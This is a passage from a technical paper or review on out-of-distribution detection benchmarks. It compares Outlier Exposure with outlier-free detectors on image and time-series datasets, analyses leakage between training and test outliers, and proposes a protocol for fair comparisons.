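The table compares AUROCs for MSP, OE and one strong detector trained without outliers. The outlier-free detectors include LogitNorm, which keeps the length of the logit vector fixed during training, and Generalized ODIN, Hsu and colleagues' classifier, which divides one output by another.

| ID data | Test outliers | MSP | A strong detector without training outliers | OE |
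|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Near-OOD | 88.0% | 92.7% (rotation prediction) | 94.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Far-OOD | 90.7% | 96.7% (LogitNorm) | 96.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | Near-OOD | 80.3% | 81.1% (largest logit) | 88.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | Far-OOD | 77.8% | 85.7% (Generalized ODIN) | 81.4% |
| ImageNet-200 | Near-OOD | 83.3% | 83.7% (MSP with a temperature) | 84.8% |
| ImageNet-200 | Far-OOD | 90.1% | 93.9% (ASH) | 89.0% |

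OE did best on all three near-OOD groups but did worse than the other strong detector on all three far-OOD groups. Zhang and colleagues conclude that training outliers help mainly when the test outliers resemble them, and do not seem to help with far-OOD data.

Training with outliers helped far-OOD detection on CIFAR, where OE raised the AUROC over MSP by 5.3 points on CIFAR-10 and 3.7 on CIFAR-100. Other detectors gained more without outliers, so OE was not the best choice there. On ImageNet-200, OE did worse than MSP on far-OOD data, so the outliers didn't help.

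Training with outliers did not always improve detection either. MCD, which trains two classifiers to disagree about outliers, used the same auxiliary images as OE. On CIFAR-100, its AUROC was 77.1% on near-OOD data and 74.7% on far-OOD data, both lower than MSP's.

### The advantage that remains on CIFAR

TIN-597 and Tiny ImageNet have no classes in common, but both are subsets of ImageNet, and the CIFAR datasets are not. The first row of the table of sources above covers this case, in which a superficial cue can raise the test score. Zhang and colleagues attribute OE's near-OOD result on CIFAR-100 to the similarity between TIN-597 and Tiny ImageNet.

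OE's near-OOD average doesn't show how much of the gain came from Tiny ImageNet, but it does set a minimum for the CIFAR-10 result. *Distilling the Unknown to Unveil Certainty* (Zhao, Cao and colleagues, 2023) lists separate MSP AUROCs for a CIFAR-100 classifier, 78.5% on CIFAR-10 and 82.1% on Tiny ImageNet, which average to the 80.3% in OpenOOD. OE averages 88.3%, so its two AUROCs add up to 176.6. Its AUROC on Tiny ImageNet can't exceed 100%, so its AUROC on CIFAR-10 must be at least 76.6%. Because this minimum is below MSP's 78.5%, the whole improvement could have come from Tiny ImageNet, without any gain on CIFAR-10.

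The same calculation favours OE more when CIFAR-10 is the ID data. OE's two AUROCs add up to 189.6%, and neither can exceed 100%, so it reached at least 89.6% on CIFAR-100, where MSP had 87.2%. OE therefore improved on MSP by at least 2.4 points on test outliers from a different source than its training outliers.

### Validation outliers in every row

The detectors listed as trained without outlier data are not strictly outlier-free, because Zhang and colleagues tune them on validation outliers. They also use the validation data to select a checkpoint during training. MSP has no settings to tune, but they may still have used outliers to select the checkpoint of its network.

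Choosing one of 16 settings can convey at most four bits about the validation outliers, while training on outliers can adjust millions of weights. Listing the two groups separately, as the benchmark does, is therefore reasonable. It would be useful to add a strictly unsupervised group, in which settings are tuned on held-out ID classes, as Mondal and colleagues tuned theirs.

### When CIFAR-10 may serve as outlier data

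Whether a dataset is a legitimate source of outliers depends on the classifier and the test. The table shows how the definitions of the three regimes apply to CIFAR-10 when the developer uses no other outliers.

| ID data | Use of CIFAR-10 images | Test outliers | Regime of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | Training outliers | SVHN or Textures | Semi-supervised |
| CIFAR-100 | Training outliers | Tiny ImageNet, without the classes it shares with CIFAR-10 | Semi-supervised |
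| CIFAR-100 | Training outliers | New CIFAR-10 images | Supervised |
| CIFAR-100 | Tuning only | SVHN or Textures | Semi-supervised |
| CIFAR-100 | Tuning only | New CIFAR-10 images | Supervised |
| CIFAR-100 | None before the test | CIFAR-10 | Unsupervised |
| SVHN | Training outliers | Textures | Semi-supervised |
| SVHN | Training outliers | CIFAR-100 | Semi-supervised, with a shared source |
| SVHN | Training outliers | New CIFAR-10 images | Supervised |
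| CIFAR-10 | Not available as outliers | Any | CIFAR-10 is the ID data |

A single detector can have results in more than one regime. If a developer trains a CIFAR-100 classifier with CIFAR-10 as the outliers, its result on SVHN is semi-supervised and its result on CIFAR-10 is supervised. An average over both test sets has no clear meaning because it mixes the two regimes.

As with the detector trained on SVHN images in the previous section, one familiar test set can distort the average. If this training raised the AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 78.5% to 99% and left Tiny ImageNet at 82.1%, OpenOOD's near-OOD average would rise from 80.3% to 90.5%, above OE's 88.3%.

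The same rule applies to the two tuning rows, even though the classifier there trains only on CIFAR-100.

The distinction may make little practical difference in the SVHN rows. Hendrycks and colleagues trained an SVHN classifier with 80 Million Tiny Images as outliers and tested it on CIFAR-10. The training and test outliers shared a source and probably categories, and the false alarm rate at 95% detection fell from 6.0% to 0.1%. But it also fell from 6.4% to 0.1% on photographs of letters from a separate dataset. House numbers look so different from most photographs that the shared source could have had little effect.

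A legitimate source is not necessarily a useful one. As described earlier, training on CIFAR-10 hardly improved a CIFAR-100 detector.

### A protocol for comparisons

The following rules would make results from different papers much easier to compare.

1. Declare every source of outliers, whether the developer used it for training, tuning, checkpoint selection or pretraining, and state its separation from each test set.
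2. Rank detectors within each regime.
3. Give all semi-supervised methods the same auxiliary data, network architecture and training budget, and try the same scores on each.
4. Rotate the outlier distributions, so that each one is held out for testing in turn.
5. Plot performance against the number of auxiliary outliers, starting from zero.
6. Report near-OOD detection, far-OOD detection and ID accuracy separately.

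The budget in the third rule should include tuning. If a new method gets 100 trials with different settings and the other methods get one each, the comparison is unfair even if training times are equal. The choice of score also matters, because a training method may do badly with MSP and well with a distance-based score.

Rotating the outliers used for training and testing stops a developer from choosing a flattering pair. OD-test, described earlier, rotates single datasets, but practical detectors need more variety. With five groups of outliers, a developer could train on four and test on the fifth, repeating this until each group has been the test set once. Datasets from the same source should be in the same group. For example, CIFAR-100 was drawn from 80 Million Tiny Images, so a detector tested on one shouldn't be trained on the other. The worst of the five results matters as much as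 the average, since a deployed detector might meet the worst case.

Plotting detection performance against the number of training outliers shows whether one method leads at every size or only at some. For example, AP-OOD's large lead over its closest competitor almost disappeared once both had plenty of auxiliary text. Researchers should also keep the number of outlier categories fixed along the curve, or plot it separately, to separate the effects of variety and size.

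A training method can lower ID accuracy without this showing in its detection scores. In OpenOOD, UDG, which sorts unlabelled data during training, reduced accuracy on ImageNet-200 from 86.4% to 68.1%. Most other training methods changed it by less than a percentage point.

Researchers also have to say what the detector should do with shifted ID images, such as a blurred photo of a dog. OpenOOD's "full-spectrum" tests count such images as ID, and the near-OOD AUROC of most methods on ImageNet-1K falls by more than 10 points. Wang and colleagues' benchmark instead treats flagging a corrupted or redrawn ImageNet image as a success. On that task, ordinary training had an average AUROC of 77.3%, and OE with photographs of scenes had 71.2%. OE did worse by this standard, but accepting more shifted images could be an advantage in OpenOOD's full-spectrum tests.

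### The protocol applied to time series

*Learning Hyperspherical Time–Frequency Representations for Time-Series Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lunardi, Shrestha and Andreoni, 2026) builds a benchmark from 158 datasets in the public UCR and UEA archives. The datasets include heart recordings, audio and human movement. Each dataset serves in turn as the ID data, with other datasets as outliers. Outliers of the same type as the ID data are near-OOD, and the rest are far-OOD.

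To prevent leakage, Lunardi and colleagues use far outliers as auxiliary data when the test uses near outliers, and near outliers when the test uses far ones. For example, an electrocardiogram detector might be trained with audio and movement data as outliers, then tested on electrocardiograms from other datasets. This rule is stricter than separating categories because it separates whole types of data. Lunardi and colleagues say the original OE allowed auxiliary and test outliers to overlap, but Hendrycks and colleagues required the two to be disjoint.

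The benchmark handles rotation well and reports near-OOD, far-OOD and ID performance separately, but some of its datasets are almost certainly too similar to count as outliers for each other. FreezerRegularTrain and FreezerSmallTrain each have 2,850 test series of length 301 in two classes, and their names suggest they differ only in the size of the training set. If both come from one distribution, any detector should get an AUROC of about 50% on that pair. All methods are tested on the same impossible pairs, so this affects absolute scores more than rankings. But the far-OOD tests use the near datasets as auxiliary outliers, so a detector for one Freezer dataset learns to reject what are really ID data.

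Their own detector, HyperTF, uses one network for the series and another for its frequencies, and trains both to place each class around its own direction on a sphere. The best score was Mahalanobis++, which scales every feature vector to length one before computing the Mahalanobis distance. The table gives the share of outliers missed when the detector accepts 95% of ID series. MixOE blends ID data with outliers.

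| Test | No auxiliary outliers | Auxiliary outliers | Auxiliary outliers with MixOE |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCR, near-OOD | 12.91% | 12.56% | 12.54% |
| UCR, far-OOD | 2.12% | 1.90% | 1.92% |
| UEA, near-OOD | 6.05% | 4.94% | 4.88% |
| UEA, far-OOD | 3.30% | 4.21% | 3.03% |

Auxiliary outliers helped slightly in three tests and made the result worse in the fourth. Lunardi and colleagues emphasise that MixOE cut the UEA far-OOD figure from 4.21% to 3.03%, but the improvement over the detector without auxiliary data is only 0.27 points. The auxiliary data also reduced the F1 score for ID classification from 82.5% to 79.1% on UCR and from 81.7% to 80.7% on UEA.

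The far pool is much larger than the near pool, so the near-OOD tests come with much more auxiliary data than the far-OOD tests. Any difference in benefit between the tests could come from the number of outliers or their type. Using a random subset of the far pool that is the same size as the near pool would separate these explanations, and repeating this at several sizes would produce the curve that the protocol requires.

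The comparison with other ways of using auxiliary data has a more serious flaw. Lunardi and colleagues score OE only by MSP, while the other methods use distances. These are the shares of near-OOD outliers missed on UEA:

| Training with auxiliary outliers | MSP | Nearest neighbour | Mahalanobis++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| OE | 76.1% | not reported | not reported |
| Two-way classifier of ID data against outliers | not reported | 16.9% | 13.3% |
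| HyperTF | 84.6% | 7.6% | 4.9% |

OE misses fewer outliers than HyperTF when both use MSP, the only score reported for both methods. This is also true on far-OOD data, where OE misses 69.3% and HyperTF misses 76.4%. The figures of 5% missed for HyperTF and 76% for OE come from different scores, so they are not a fair comparison of the two methods.

MSP works very badly on these datasets however the network is trained. For an ordinary classifier on UCR, replacing MSP with the plain Mahalanobis distance reduced the share of near outliers missed from 67.0% to 15.8%, with no change to the network. OE might improve just as much with the same change of score. The comparison between HyperTF and the two-way classifier is sound, and HyperTF performs better under both distance scores.

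### Lending noise to methods that need photographs

The paper by Zhao and colleagues shows that giving every method the same outliers is not always enough for a fair comparison. Their method, Confidence Amendment (CA), starts from Gaussian noise and changes it in 1,000 small steps that each tend to make a trained classifier more confident. They treat early images in the sequence as outliers and late ones as ID data, and train a second network on both. To keep the early images from receiving high confidence, they blend the classifier's predictions with equal probabilities, most strongly at the start. The CA⁻ version works without the original training data, which CA⁺ uses.

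Zhao and colleagues compared CA with three methods designed for auxiliary outliers. DOS selects hard outliers from many clusters, DivOE (labelled "DOE") alters outliers to make them harder, and GReg encourages the score to change smoothly around the training examples. For what they call a fair comparison, they gave these methods the outlier distribution from CA's own synthesis, which appears to be the initial Gaussian noise. The table shows AUROCs averaged over eight test sets. The MSP row comes from their main results.

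| Detector | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 90.7% | 79.7% | 82.1% |
| DivOE | 91.1% | 77.9% | 78.1% |
| DOS | 92.2% | 81.5% | 82.8% |
| GReg | 92.4% | 82.1% | 82.9% |
| CA⁻ | 93.6% | 83.5% | 83.5% |
| CA⁺ | 96.0% | 85.2% | 87.8% |

The three competing methods never scored far above MSP, and DivOE scored below it twice. One would expect this from training on noise, because noise is easy to recognise and a network learns little from it about unfamiliar photographs. DOS has no meaningful variety to select from when every candidate is Gaussian noise.

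Under the definitions used here, all these detectors are unsupervised, because none was trained on real outliers. The experiment is a legitimate test of which method works best for a developer who has only noise. It does not show that CA makes better use of auxiliary data than methods built for real images, although Zhao and colleagues interpret it that way.

OpenOOD and the CA⁺ paper used the same type of network and similar training, and their average MSP results for the CIFAR test groups agree to within 0.3 points. On the six test sets that both papers used, we can therefore roughly compare CA⁺ with plain OE trained on TIN-597.

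| ID data | Test outliers | CA⁺ | OE with TIN-597 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Near-OOD | 92.6% | 94.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Far-OOD | 96.9% | 96.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | Near-OOD | 81.1% | 88.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | Far-OOD | 85.9% | 81.4% |

Averaged over the six test sets, OE and CA⁺ are almost equal on CIFAR-10 (95.6% for OE, 95.5% for CA⁺) and close on CIFAR-100 (83.7% for OE, 84.3% for CA⁺). With real photographs as outliers, the original OE method from 2018 therefore matches CA⁺, which had seemed well ahead of OE's more recent successors. OE's near-OOD results benefit because TIN-597 and Tiny ImageNet share a source. CA⁺ does very well for a detector that needs no real outliers, and its far-OOD results are better than OE's.

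A fairer experiment would have two parts. The first would compare CA with other methods that generate their own outliers. The second would give every method, including CA, the same collection of photographs.

### The best detector, whatever its data

Someone deploying a detector may object that separating methods by regime is irrelevant to their needs. A hospital wants to catch as many unsuitable scans as possible and doesn't care whether the best detector was trained on auxiliary outliers. If good outlier data are available, it would be foolish not to use them.

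The objection is right about deployment. To choose a detector, the hospital should run an open comparison, where each method may use any data the hospital could obtain before deployment. The ranking can then include methods from different regimes. The test outliers should represent what the detector will meet in use, and nobody should have used them to develop or choose a detector. If the hospital expects a known type of faulty scan and can collect examples, the comparison should include a supervised detector, and the test should include new examples of that fault. The test should also include some unfamiliar faults, unless the hospital is sure it has seen every kind.

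An open comparison doesn't show why one method beat another. If a new loss with a better image collection beats OE with a worse one, another hospital can't tell whether to copy the loss or the collection. Finding out requires the controlled comparison, with the same data, network, budget and scores. To test whether auxiliary outliers help at all, a researcher can train one method with and without them.

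The best choice in an open comparison can also depend on the mixture of outliers. On ImageNet-200, OE had an AUROC of 84.8% on near-OOD data and 89.0% on far-OOD data, while ASH, which trains on no outliers, had 82.4% and 93.9%. The AUROC for a mixture is the weighted average of the two. If a share w of the outliers is near-OOD, OE is better when

84.8w + 89.0(1 − w) > 82.4w + 93.9(1 − w)

which means that w has to be above about 67%. A developer who expects mostly close relatives of the known classes should prefer OE, and one who expects mostly unrelated images should prefer ASH.
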